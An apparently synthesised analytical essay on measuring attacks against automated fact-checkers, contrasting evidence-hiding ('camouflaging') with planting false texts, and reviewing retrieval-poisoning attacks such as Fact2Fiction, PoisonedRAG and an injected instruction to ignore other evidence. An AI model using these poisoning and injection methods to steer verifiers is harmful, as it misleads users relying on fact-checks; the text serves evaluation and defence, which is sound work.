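Abdelnabi and Fritz report only accuracy for the three additional verifiers, so the evidence for the wide gap in NEI share between camouflaging and planting comes from one verifier, KGAT with BERT. Because verifiers differ greatly in how readily they return NEI, a low share on another system would not by itself show that a camouflaging attack had become a planting attack.

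### Two misreadings in a survey

The survey by Liu and colleagues reprints these results correctly in its appendix but misinterprets two of them in the text. It states that under the "omitting paraphrase" attack, KGAT "mistakenly retrieves 54.4%" of the altered evidence, and that this changes SUP and REF verdicts to NEI. This treats attack recall as the retriever's error rate, but the altered sentences replaced relevant originals that the retriever was supposed to find. If KGAT had retrieved none of the altered sentences, the attack would have hidden the evidence completely. The attack failed to hide the 54.4% that KGAT retrieved, although some of those sentences no longer contained the deciding fact.

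The reading would make more sense for a planting attack, where the retriever would ideally return none of the false text. Even then, "mistakenly" would be a strong word, because the retriever selects text for relevance and cannot judge whether it is true.

Liu and colleagues also write that "contextualized replace" is "effective in reversing the verdict of SUP/REF claims" despite the low retrieval rate of its sentences. A reversal is a change from SUP to REF or from REF to SUP, but 69.3% of the changed verdicts were abstentions (NEI), so at most 30.7% can have been reversals. The word "despite" is also misleading, because a camouflaging attack is meant to produce a low retrieval rate.

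The survey's overview of attacks contains similar confusions. It lists the target of the look-alike character attack as a change from SUP to REF or the reverse, but the attack program only lowered the probability of the correct verdict, without aiming for a particular wrong one. The same entry for lexical variation correctly describes the program's goal, but not the result. The overview also lists the retriever-guided form of claim-aligned rewriting under "disrupted retrieval". However, this attack worked by planting evidence, since the retriever returned 86% to 99% of its sentences and almost none of the changed verdicts became NEI.

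### Diagnosing an attack

A result can mean different things depending on whether the attacker edited existing evidence or added new text, so the table below gives two diagnoses for each pattern. "High" and "low" are relative to two reference levels for the system under test. The first is how often the retriever returned the same sentences before the attack, and the second is the share of changed verdicts that become NEI when researchers delete the evidence.

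| Accuracy loss | Attack recall | NEI share of changes | Diagnosis if evidence was edited | Diagnosis if text was added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | High | Successful camouflaging: the retriever no longer finds the evidence | Fits neither aim: the added text seldom reached the verifier, so look for another cause |
| Large | High | High | Successful camouflaging: the verifier receives the evidence but cannot use it | Failed planting that causes abstentions, by displacing or contradicting the original evidence |
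| Large | High | Low | Planting by replacement: the edits reversed the meaning | Successful planting |
| Large | Low | Low | Fits neither aim: the evidence is hidden, but the verifier guesses instead of abstaining | Fits neither aim, unless the few retrieved texts account for the changes |
| Small | High | Any | The deciding fact survived the edits, or other evidence was sufficient | The verifier received the text but it had little effect |
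| Small | Low | Any | The attack hid text that the verifier did not need | Failed planting: the retriever did not find the text |
| None, but many verdicts changed | Any | Any | Gains and losses cancel out: examine the transition table | Gains and losses cancel out: examine the transition table |

"Omitting generate" fits the first row, look-alike characters chosen using the verifier fit the second, and claim-aligned rewriting fits the third. Lexical variation is close to the sixth row because the retriever missed more than half of the altered sentences, but accuracy fell only moderately.

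A large accuracy loss with low recall and a low NEI share can occur even when nobody has planted false text. This can happen when a camouflaging attack hides evidence from a verifier that rarely returns NEI. Qiu and colleagues trained such a verifier on undecisive sentences from predictable positions, and it returned SUP for 91% of the claims whose evidence was insufficient. If an attacker hid the evidence about a set of false claims from such a system, it would confirm most of them. Deleting that evidence would produce the same verdicts, which would show that the loss came from missing evidence.

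When an attacker adds text and most changed verdicts become NEI, researchers may disagree on whether the attack succeeded. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of planting attacks on fact-checkers that use retrieved text, counts only changes between SUP and REF as successes. It contrasts this rule with that of Abdelnabi and Fritz, who treat NEI as successful camouflaging. Under *ADMIT*'s rule, a planting attack that makes the system abstain has failed, even if accuracy drops sharply. Accuracy and the NEI share together show that the user lost correct verdicts even though the attacker did not get the chosen ones.

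High recall with little damage usually means that the planted text is unconvincing. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that false evidence has to support a wrong verdict as well as rank highly. Simple contradictions, such as a sentence with "not" inserted, often lack the tone of real evidence and fail to mislead the verifier. The damage can also depend on the dataset. On claims with six possible verdicts, the loss in F1 grew as the system retrieved more text, and with it more false evidence. On a dataset with three verdicts, the loss stayed low and did not rise steadily. These results come from a single run.

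An NEI share in the middle of the range may mean that an attack combined two methods. None of the fifteen attacks had a share between 11.4% and 69.3%, but the share was 38.4% when Abdelnabi and Fritz both deleted the gold evidence for SUP claims and added false sentences. A researcher who didn't know how the evidence had changed could not tell this combination from a single clumsy attack without examining the retrieved sentences for the claims whose verdicts changed.

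## Is "not enough information" a wrong answer when the evidence has been damaged?

Every verdict that an attack turns from SUP or REF into NEI counts as an error in accuracy scores. But if the attacker has removed the deciding fact, NEI may be the only verdict that the remaining text justifies. It is wrong when judged against the claim's original label, which reflects the facts as annotators found them, but may be correct when judged against the evidence the verifier received. Qiu and colleagues follow the second standard, defining NEI as a property of a claim together with a set of evidence.

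The false claim "Weekly Idol is hosted by Yoo Jae Suk" illustrates the difference. Suppose the attacker has removed the hosts' names from the deciding sentence, and none of the other four retrieved sentences names a host.

| Verdict | Score against the original label | Score against the evidence received |
|---|---|---|
| REF | 1 | 0 |
| NEI | 0 | 1 |
| SUP | 0 | 0 |

The same "not enough information" verdict can score 0 or 1. A "refuted" verdict agrees with the facts, but the verifier must have guessed or relied on something it learned in training.

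In FEVER, the original label depends on what Wikipedia contains, so it is not quite a statement about the world either. If an attacker edited the only sentence that decides a claim on the live site, an annotator who started work afterwards should choose "not enough information". The original label therefore describes the claim in relation to Wikipedia before the attack.

More seriously, the evidence standard counts a verdict as correct even when planted evidence has misled the verifier. If the only relevant sentence the verifier receives is a planted one that names Yoo Jae Suk as host, SUP follows from the text and scores 1, although it is the verdict the attacker wanted. The evidence standard is useful for testing whether a verifier reads its evidence properly, but the original label is a better test of the verdicts users receive from the whole system.

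Some researchers already score NEI according to the evidence the model received. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) treats NEI as correct when the retriever missed the summary of the article that matches the claim, and as wrong when the retriever found it. This avoids penalising the model when retrieval fails.

### Do verifiers notice missing evidence?

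In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues removed information from the gold evidence for claims in three datasets: FEVER, HoVer (whose claims need sentences from several Wikipedia pages) and VitaminC (whose claims come from factual edits to Wikipedia). A program deleted either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a prepositional phrase, a subordinate clause, an adverb, a number or part of a date. It used a grammatical analysis of each sentence to keep the remaining text fluent and avoid reversing its meaning.

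The researchers then gave the shortened evidence to three verifiers, based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used only claims that all three had classified correctly with the full evidence, and selected 1,000 cases for each of three outcomes: all the verifiers still classified the evidence as sufficient, all classified it as insufficient, or their classifications differed. Three annotators judged each case without using outside knowledge, and the majority decided whether the label should change to "not enough information". Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

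| Verifiers' judgement | Annotators: evidence still sufficient | Annotators: NEI |
|---|---|---|
| All three: sufficient | 570 | 430 |
| Disagreement | 177 | 823 |
| All three: insufficient | 28 | 972 |

The three verifiers were nearly always right when they all found the evidence insufficient, but when they all found it sufficient, they had missed a real gap in 43% of cases. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases for each outcome, so 43% is not the rate at which verifiers miss gaps in general.

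The verifiers failed to detect missing sentences more often than missing phrases. Among the cases that all three classified as sufficient, annotators disagreed with the verifiers in 69% of those with a deleted sentence and 26% of those with a deleted phrase. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the verifiers have difficulty combining facts from several sentences, and so fail to detect when one is missing. Among the smaller deletions, the verifiers detected 63% of the gaps left by deleted dates but only 21% of those left by deleted adverbs. For example, one FEVER claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the adverb, the evidence shows that he revised it but not how much.

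Changing the standard reverses what these results mean. If the verifiers kept their original verdicts in the 430 cases, scoring against the original label would mark those verdicts correct and the 972 justified abstentions wrong. By this measure, a verifier that ignored its evidence and judged claims by their wording would look immune to camouflaging. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists this method of deleting text as an attack on evidence, although Atanasova and colleagues count NEI as the right response to it.

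Verifiers can be trained to detect missing evidence without losing accuracy elsewhere. Atanasova and colleagues added training examples with deleted evidence, which raised BERT's macro-F1 from 58 to 75 on their HoVer cases and from 60 to 67 on their FEVER cases. Its scores on the ordinary test sets also rose by about one point each.

### Tests of newer language models

Large language models can recognise insufficient evidence, but a model may score well on such examples only because it often answers NEI. Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct returned NEI for 52 (96%) of the 54 examples that Qiu and colleagues had confirmed as insufficient. On a wider test set, it returned NEI for 45% of claims when the true share was 34.5%, and its F1 for REF was 0.53. After training on a mixture of all the kinds of insufficient evidence, it recognised fewer of the 54 examples (86%, averaged over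 five training runs), but its overall share of NEI verdicts almost exactly matched the true share and its F1 for REF rose to 0.80.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) withheld the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims and supplied only passages written for other claims. Single models and procedures that combined several model roles still gave a decisive verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't count all of these verdicts as clear errors, since a model may know the answer from its training.

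Unrelated passages are an easy test because they are obviously off topic. Related text was much harder to handle in the earlier experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues on claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0. Their system answered 49 of 65 NEI claims correctly when it used a small store of evidence, which often held nothing about an NEI claim's subject. With all of Wikipedia available, it answered only 14 correctly, and 48 of its 51 errors were SUP or REF verdicts. Some of those verdicts may have been justified, given how much evidence FEVER's annotators missed, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

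The rule that turns a model's scores into a verdict can also suppress NEI. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), one system scored how strongly each retrieved sentence supported a claim, contradicted it, or did neither, but its final step compared only support with contradiction. In one case, "neither" had 97% of the total weight, yet the system answered "Support". Three large language models answered the same case correctly. Overall, the system gave a decisive verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that should have received NEI.

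### False claims without counter-evidence

NEI can be the justified verdict on a false claim even when nobody has tampered with the evidence. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the claim appeared, probably no source had stated that vaccine production would not kill these sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

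Glockner and colleagues examined how professional fact-checkers had refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to identify the claimant's source or reasoning and show that it was unreliable or didn't support the claim. A system that searches for text similar to the claim cannot establish where the claim came from, so a careful system of this kind would have to abstain on most of these claims. Each abstention would count as an error under the original-label standard, because a human refuted the claim.

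In another five cases, the fact-checkers rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it. If an automated system adopted this rule, an attacker who used camouflaging to hide the evidence for a true claim would make the system return REF instead of NEI. The attacker could then have true statements declared false without planting anything.

When professional fact-checkers have already checked a claim, their articles are often the main evidence against it. Glockner and colleagues studied MultiFC, a large dataset of real claims, and found that the evidence for 69.7% of its 16,244 misinformation claims included text that came from a fact-checking article or repeated its conclusion. They inspected 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found no refuting evidence for 63 of them. Hiding fact-checkers' articles and the pages that repeat them would therefore probably make many real claims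 undecidable. If nobody has checked a claim yet, there may be no evidence against it to hide.

### A safer failure, or the one the attacker wants?

An NEI verdict marks the claim as unresolved and doesn't endorse a falsehood. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) argues that in high-stakes work an abstention can be preferable to a confident wrong answer. A person who then examines the claim can consult other sources or trace its origin, as the fact-checkers did with the sharks. A SUP verdict based on planted evidence gives users no reason to check further.

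But camouflaging is meant to produce NEI verdicts. A false claim then goes unrefuted, and Abdelnabi and Fritz warn that the lack of a definite verdict may give users a false sense of security. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which an "unsure" answer from a language model was not neutral in its effect on readers. An attack on many claims also creates work for reviewers. In the invented example of 1,000 claims, attack A raises the number of NEI verdicts from 100 to 370. If each takes half an hour to review, the total review time grows from 50 to 185 hours, and false claims may spread further while they wait. Reviewers who open the same edited page may not find the missing fact either.

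The harm done by an NEI verdict therefore depends largely on what happens next. If a newsroom reviews every NEI claim using independent sources, the verdict mainly adds time. A platform that attaches warnings only to refuted claims would let a false claim through after either NEI or SUP, so the two verdicts are almost equally harmful there.

### Giving the errors different costs

A cost-weighted score makes this judgement explicit. If each NEI verdict on a SUP or REF claim costs a, and each opposite verdict costs b, then

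total cost = a × NEI verdicts + b × opposite verdicts

Attack A leaves 370 NEI and 130 opposite verdicts, so its total penalty is 370a + 130b. Attack B leaves 115 NEI and 385 opposite verdicts, for a total penalty of 115a + 385b. The table sets b to 1 and varies a.

| Cost of an NEI verdict | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 385 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 222.5 | 413.75 |
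| 0.5 | 150 | 315 | 442.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 685 | 557.5 |

The two attacks are equally costly when 255a = 255b, so their ranking changes at a cost ratio a/b of exactly 1. Attack B is worse whenever an abstention costs less than an opposite verdict. The ratio is 1 because both attacks leave the same number of wrong verdicts. In general, if N is the number of NEI verdicts and O the number of opposite verdicts after each attack, the ranking changes at

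a/b = (O_B − O_A) / (N_A − N_B)

Suppose a weaker version of attack B changes only 100 correct verdicts, 5 to NEI and 95 to the opposite verdict. The ratio is then (195 − 130) / (370 − 105), or about 0.25. Attack A is now more harmful unless an NEI verdict is less than about a quarter as harmful as an opposite verdict.

The same calculation can compare two real attacks by Abdelnabi and Fritz, if we assume that the lost accuracy equals the number of changed verdicts. For every 100 targeted claims, "omitting generate", a camouflaging attack, changed about 36.7 verdicts to NEI and reversed 5.1. Claim-aligned rewriting, with the verifier selecting the sentences, changed about 0.6 to NEI and reversed 32.2. The two attacks are equally harmful if a change to NEI is about 0.75 times as bad as a reversal. A user who considers it worse than that has more reason to worry about "omitting generate".

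The two kinds of opposite verdict can also carry different penalties. For scientific claims, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes a larger penalty for false support than for false refutation, and none for abstention. A zero penalty for abstention is unsuitable for measuring attacks, because an attack that turned all 1,000 verdicts into NEI would reduce the total penalty from 100 to 0 and look like an improvement.

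### Defences that abstain more often

The same problem affects the evaluation of defences. A system that always answers NEI is completely resistant to planting, because no false evidence can change its verdict, but it is useless. Less extreme caution can have a similar but smaller effect. Suppose a developer makes the system in the invented example require stronger evidence before it decides.

| System | Evidence | Correct | Opposite | NEI |
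|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Original | Attack B | 500 | 385 | 115 |
| Cautious | Intact | 550 | 50 | 400 |
| Cautious | Attack B | 400 | 120 | 480 |

Attack B lowers the original system's accuracy by 30 points and the cautious system's by 15. It adds 285 opposite verdicts for the original system and 70 for the cautious one. A paper that reported only these changes would make the cautious system look far more robust, and would leave out that it decides fewer claims correctly even under attack (400, against 500) and that, with intact evidence, it abstains on four in ten of the claims it should decide.

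This last figure is the clean NEI rate, the share of SUP and REF claims that receive NEI when the evidence is intact. It excludes NEI claims because abstaining on those is correct. Any evaluation of a defence should report this rate, which is 10% for the original system and 40% for the cautious one.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If an abstention carries half the penalty of an opposite verdict, the cautious system's total penalty with intact evidence is 250, compared with 150 for the less cautious system. Under attack B, the totals are 360 and 442.5. The cautious system has the lower overall penalty only if the attacker targets more than about 55% of claims.

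Clean NEI rates differ widely between real systems. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten language models identical evidence for 215 SUP and REF claims, the number that ended as NEI ranged from 17 (8%) to 82 (38%). They didn't check whether the evidence was complete for every claim, so some abstentions may have been justified. But differences in evidence cannot explain the gap between the models. Comparing how well these models resist planting would be misleading without their clean NEI rates.

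Safeguards can raise the clean NEI rate in ways their designers did not intend. Pavlíček and colleagues' system runs an extra check on claims that report what someone said, and replaces the verdict with NEI if the evidence doesn't establish the speaker and the statement. This check replaced ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One claim, about the share of revenue that "goes to states" in Nigeria, triggered it because the program wrongly parsed "states" as a verb. Together, the system's safeguards barely changed the number of correct verdicts on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 but lowered it from 71 to 65 on 100 AVeriTeC claims. A developer who tested them only on FEVER would have missed this drop.

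### Plotting coverage against error

Research on abstention uses two figures to separate caution from reliability. Coverage is the share of claims that a system decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong:

coverage = decided claims / all claims

selective risk = wrong decisions / decided claims

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces weighing errors against rejections to work by Chow in 1970. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) stresses that neither accuracy on answered cases nor coverage is sufficient alone. For example, *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* reports 97.8% accuracy on decided claims at 93.7% coverage, so out of every 100 claims, the system got about two wrong and left about six undecided.

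For the invented systems, the two figures are as follows.

| System | Evidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| Original | Attack A | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Original | Attack B | 88.5% | 43.5% |
| Cautious | Intact | 60.0% | 8.3% |
| Cautious | Attack B | 52.0% | 23.1% |

Attack A mainly reduces the original system's coverage, while attack B raises its selective risk and leaves coverage almost unchanged. Attack A also raises the risk somewhat, because it removes many correct decisions while the system's earlier errors remain.

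If a system gives a confidence score for each verdict, its results can be plotted as a curve of risk against coverage instead of a single point. Abdaljalil and colleagues let their system answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers risk. They treat NEI as an ordinary verdict, separate from abstention, so a confident NEI counts towards coverage. Other researchers treat NEI as an abstention, which is also the definition used in the table above, so researchers need to state which definition they use.

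Readers can compare two curves at a fixed coverage or a fixed error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers to test questions. At 80% coverage, the better method reduced the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. At an error rate of 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%.

A flat curve means that abstaining doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a tool for detecting invented citations. The tool's false-alarm rate was 5.1% over all entries and 5.6% over those where it gave a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same evidence and similarly found that the larger models abstained far more often than the smallest but were no more accurate when they gave a verdict. A model with 27 billion parameters was right on 156 of the 300 claims, and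 one from the same family with 9 billion was right on 186.

These curves also allow a fairer test of a defence. Under attack B, the cautious system has a selective risk of 23.1% at 52% coverage, while the original has a risk of 43.5% at 88.5% coverage. Much of that difference might disappear if the developer raised the original system's confidence threshold until it also decided 52% of the claims. If its risk under attack then fell to about 23%, the defence would offer no benefit over a stricter threshold.

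## Do the measures work for fact-checkers built on language models and web search?

Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked a system that searched Wikipedia, passed five sentences to a verifier and returned one of three verdicts. Many fact-checkers of 2025 and 2026 instead send several queries to the open web, have a large language model judge the results and choose from four or more verdicts. Accuracy under attack means the same thing for these systems, but recall of altered evidence and the share of changed verdicts that become "not enough information" (NEI) need adjusting. Recent studies seldom report either of these two measures in a form comparable with the older results.

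### What has changed

The AVeriTeC dataset pairs each claim with documents collected through Google Search. According to *Fact2Fiction*, these documents come from 397,491 sources, including platforms where anyone can post. On the open web, an attacker can easily publish a new page but can rarely overwrite someone else's, so planting is usually more practical than camouflaging.

Web retrieval also misses much of the evidence even without an attack. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared five retrieval methods on AVeriTeC. The best had a recall of only 12.6% for the annotated evidence in its top five results. KGAT's retriever reached 94% on FEVER, although the scoring rules differ. Across the models tested on AVeriTeC, verdicts were 14 to 22 points more accurate with the annotated evidence than with retrieved evidence. An attacker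 who camouflages an annotated page may achieve nothing, because the system would have missed the page anyway. The reference level for attack recall can therefore be far below 100%.

Some systems also split a claim into smaller questions. InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, searches for evidence on each sub-question and combines the answers. Another system, DEFAME, plans new searches as evidence comes in. For the claim that Sean Connery refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial, one sub-question is who first published the story. The answer is Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. A search on this sub-question is unlikely to return a planted text in which friends of Connery confirm the letter, because the text doesn't address who first published the story.

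A system that runs several searches can retrieve the same planted text more than once, which complicates attack recall. Suppose an attacker plants eight texts, and the system sends five queries that return five texts each. Ten of the 25 results are planted texts, but four of these are repeats, so the system has retrieved six different ones. The poisoned share is 10/25, or 40%. Attack recall is 6/8, or 75%, if each text counts once. Counting the repeats would give 10/8, or 125%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

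A large language model may also have learned the answer during training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed supporting evidence step by step and found that the verdicts of standard verifiers often stayed the same. The verifiers' internal states shifted towards those produced by the claim alone, which suggests that they were relying on knowledge from training. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence, the model with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 claims. It repeated its earlier verdict on 33 of them, and 27 of its verdicts matched the annotators' label.

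Camouflaging can therefore hide all the evidence from such a model without changing its verdict. Low attack recall with little loss of accuracy might mean that other evidence was sufficient, or that the model needed no evidence. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also running the system on the claims without any evidence.

The same system may also return different verdicts for the same claim. Suppose it returns REF in 80% of runs and NEI in the other 20%. If researchers include the claim because the first run was correct, a second run still has a 20% chance of being wrong without any attack.

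AVeriTeC has four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Distinguishing the last two helps diagnose attacks, because hiding evidence should lead to "not enough evidence", while planting a false text beside a true one may lead to "conflicting evidence". However, models may not use these verdicts as intended. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) similarly separates "insufficient" from "mixed" evidence, and reports that language models acting as judges under-use the verdicts that take neither side.

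### Reversals and other failures in Fact2Fiction

The attack in *Fact2Fiction* plants false texts aimed at a system's sub-questions. The attacker submits the claim and reads the system's justification for its verdict. One language model then plans false answers that contradict the justification, and another writes short texts to support those answers. For example, a system refuted the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, because the bill leaves people free to grow food for themselves. The planned false answer was that strict registration rules severely limit growing food for personal use.

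The researchers tested the attack on DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches only once, using AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. For each system, they kept only the claims it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, which left 269, 274 and 265 claims respectively. For each claim, they planted between 1% and 8% as many texts as there were genuine ones, or roughly 8 to 66 for a claim with the average of 823 genuine texts.

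They report three rates:

attack success rate = claims whose verdict was reversed / all claims tested

system fail rate = claims with any wrong verdict after the attack / all claims tested

successful injection rate = planted texts retrieved / all texts retrieved

The successful injection rate is the poisoned share under another name, not attack recall.

Every reversal is also a failure, and the success and fail rates cover the same claims. Subtracting one from the other therefore gives the share of claims that failed in some other way:

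other failures = system fail rate − attack success rate

With a 1% budget, Fact2Fiction reversed DEFAME's verdicts on 114 of 269 claims, a success rate of 42.4%. The fail rate was 55.8%, or 150 claims, including those 114. The other 36 therefore became "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". This subtraction would be invalid if one rate covered all claims and the other only those the system had judged correctly.

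All the tested verdicts were correct before the attack, so each failure is also a changed verdict. Dividing the other failures by the fail rate gives an upper limit for the NEI share of changes. For DEFAME the limit is 36/150, or 24%. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 24%, because the published rates don't separate "not enough evidence" from "conflicting evidence".

The table compares Fact2Fiction with PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

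| System | Budget | Attack | Poisoned share | Success rate | Fail rate | Other failures | Other failures as share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | PoisonedRAG | 65.6% | 33.5% | 47.6% | 14.1% | 30% |
| DEFAME | 1% | Fact2Fiction | 64.8% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 13.4% | 24% |
| DEFAME | 8% | PoisonedRAG | 83.9% | 42.4% | 53.9% | 11.5% | 21% |
| DEFAME | 8% | Fact2Fiction | 95.1% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 11.1% | 15% |
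| InFact | 1% | PoisonedRAG | 24.7% | 35.8% | 53.6% | 17.8% | 33% |
| InFact | 1% | Fact2Fiction | 25.4% | 46.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% | 30% |
| InFact | 8% | PoisonedRAG | 63.2% | 45.3% | 64.2% | 18.9% | 29% |
| InFact | 8% | Fact2Fiction | 82.7% | 59.9% | 77.0% | 17.1% | 22% |

Most of the failures were reversals, as expected from planting. The upper limits of 15% to 33% are still higher than the NEI shares of 2% to 11% that Abdelnabi and Fritz found for their planting attacks. "Conflicting evidence" verdicts may explain part of the difference, since the genuine texts remained available. A cruder attack, which planted the claim itself or a statement that it was false, succeeded against DEFAME only 17.8% of the time at the 1% budget. About half of the failures it caused were not reversals.

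The poisoned share is a poor guide for comparing damage between systems. At the 1% budget, about 65% of the texts DEFAME retrieved under Fact2Fiction were planted, compared with 25% for InFact, yet the attack reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts. The share is more useful within one system. Removing the false answers tailored to DEFAME's justifications hardly changed the poisoned share at the 8% budget (94.7% instead of 95.1%) but lowered the success rate from 63.6% to 59.9%, so the tailored answers mainly made the planted texts more persuasive. Removing the search queries placed in front of the texts lowered the poisoned share to 83.8% and the success rate to 49.4%.

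As in the tests by Zou and colleagues, attack recall falls when the attacker plants more texts than the system can retrieve. Against the simple system, which retrieves five texts per claim, Fact2Fiction's attack recall fell from about 41% at the 1% budget to about 7% at the 8% budget, while its success rate rose from 43.4% to 65.7%.

The difference between the fail rate and the success rate also matters for judging defences. One defence groups the retrieved texts by similarity and discards tightly packed groups, because planted texts often resemble each other. The results below are for DEFAME at the 1% budget.

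| Attack | Defence | Success rate | Fail rate | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | None | 33.5% | 47.6% | 14.1% |
| PoisonedRAG | Filter | 10.0% | 35.3% | 25.3% |
| Fact2Fiction | None | 42.4% | 55.8% | 13.4% |
| Fact2Fiction | Filter | 26.0% | 47.2% | 21.2% |

On DEFAME, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate by 70% but its fail rate by only 26%. With the filter, DEFAME reversed far fewer verdicts but more often failed to decide claims that it had judged correctly before. The filter may have discarded genuine texts too, since true reports of the same fact also resemble each other. On InFact, the filter lowered both rates by similar amounts, so its effect depends on the system.

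Random variation could account for some of the failures. The language models ran at a temperature of 1.0, which allows different outputs for the same input. The researchers selected claims that the systems had judged correctly without an attack, so any later change in the verdict counts as a failure, even if it happened by chance. The main results don't include a second run without an attack for comparison.

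### Recall when the benchmark supplies the evidence

Some benchmarks skip the search and give the verifier evidence directly. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one with 638 claims about politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday life. Its name refers to generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools will select and cite them. An attacker can use the same techniques to promote false pages.

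In the main tests, the verifier receives three documents per claim, and the researchers replace none, one, two or all three with false ones. The claim and its label stay the same. The verifier chooses from six verdicts: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false", "false" and "uncertain". "Uncertain" covers both insufficient and highly conflicting evidence, which are separate verdicts in AVeriTeC.

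Attack recall is not informative in this design because every false document selected for the test reaches the verifier, so recall would be 100% however effective the attack was. The researchers set the poisoned share at 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it doesn't measure how well an attack gets through a search engine. The advantage is that, apart from random variation, any change in accuracy must come from the documents and how the verifier handles them. *GPE* also has a mode in which the tested system sends its own search queries. Recall would be informative there, but the published results use the supplied documents.

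Wang and colleagues tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, each with four ways of processing evidence. "Direct" makes a single judgement. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages, and SAFE checks each fact separately. One of the four attacks, ATA, edits decisive details in genuine documents, such as names, dates and amounts. Another, Ignore Injection, inserts an instruction to disregard the other evidence and return a particular verdict.

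The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed by a mean score that gives partial credit for verdicts close to the correct one.

| Model and method | Attack | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Direct | ATA | 52.7 / 84.4 | 39.2 / 67.4 | 30.4 / 53.1 | 8.8 / 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | ATA | 51.7 / 82.5 | 9.2 / 61.4 | 7.1 / 58.0 | 9.1 / 51.0 |
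| GPT-5.4, Direct | Ignore Injection | 50.2 / 77.2 | 40.9 / 66.1 | 7.5 / 20.5 | 1.9 / 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | Ignore Injection | 53.9 / 84.7 | 52.5 / 83.7 | 53.3 / 81.7 | 42.8 / 70.7 |

DeepSeek's accuracy with the direct method falls with each false document, while GPT-5.4 with RAFTS loses nearly all its accuracy after the first, so a test at a single ratio could rank the systems misleadingly. STEEL hardly reacts to the inserted instruction until all three documents are false, but it isn't robust in general. With GPT-5.4 and three ATA documents, its accuracy fell to 6.3%. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences may be due to chance.

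Averaged over both models and all methods, accuracy with three false documents ranged from 9.2% (ATA) to 14.6% (Ignore Injection). Choosing one of the six verdicts at random would average 16.7%. The false documents therefore steered the verifier towards wrong verdicts as well as depriving it of information. Wang and colleagues attribute the verdicts that remained correct partly to the models' own knowledge.

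The mean score adds something that accuracy doesn't show. Its scale runs from "false" (0) to "true" (4). If o(y) is the position of the correct verdict and o(v) that of the system's verdict, a wrong verdict other than "uncertain" scores

1 − |o(y) − o(v)| / 4

A system's verdict scores 1 if it exactly matches the correct verdict. If only one of the two is "uncertain", the score is 0. With three ATA documents, DeepSeek with the direct method and GPT-5.4 with RAFTS both have an accuracy of about 9%, but their mean scores are 27.0 and 51.0 respectively. The wrong verdicts from GPT-5.4 with RAFTS were evidently more often close to the correct ones.

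However, the score doesn't show whether a changed verdict is an abstention or a reversal. Suppose a system correctly judges 100 false claims, and three attacks each change 40 of its verdicts.

| The 40 changed verdicts become | Accuracy | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false | 60% | 90 |
| Uncertain | 60% | 60 |
| True | 60% | 60 |

The mean score is therefore the same whether the verdict is "uncertain", as a camouflaging attack intends, or "true", as a planting attack intends. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, macro-F1 and the mean score, but not how many verdicts became "uncertain".

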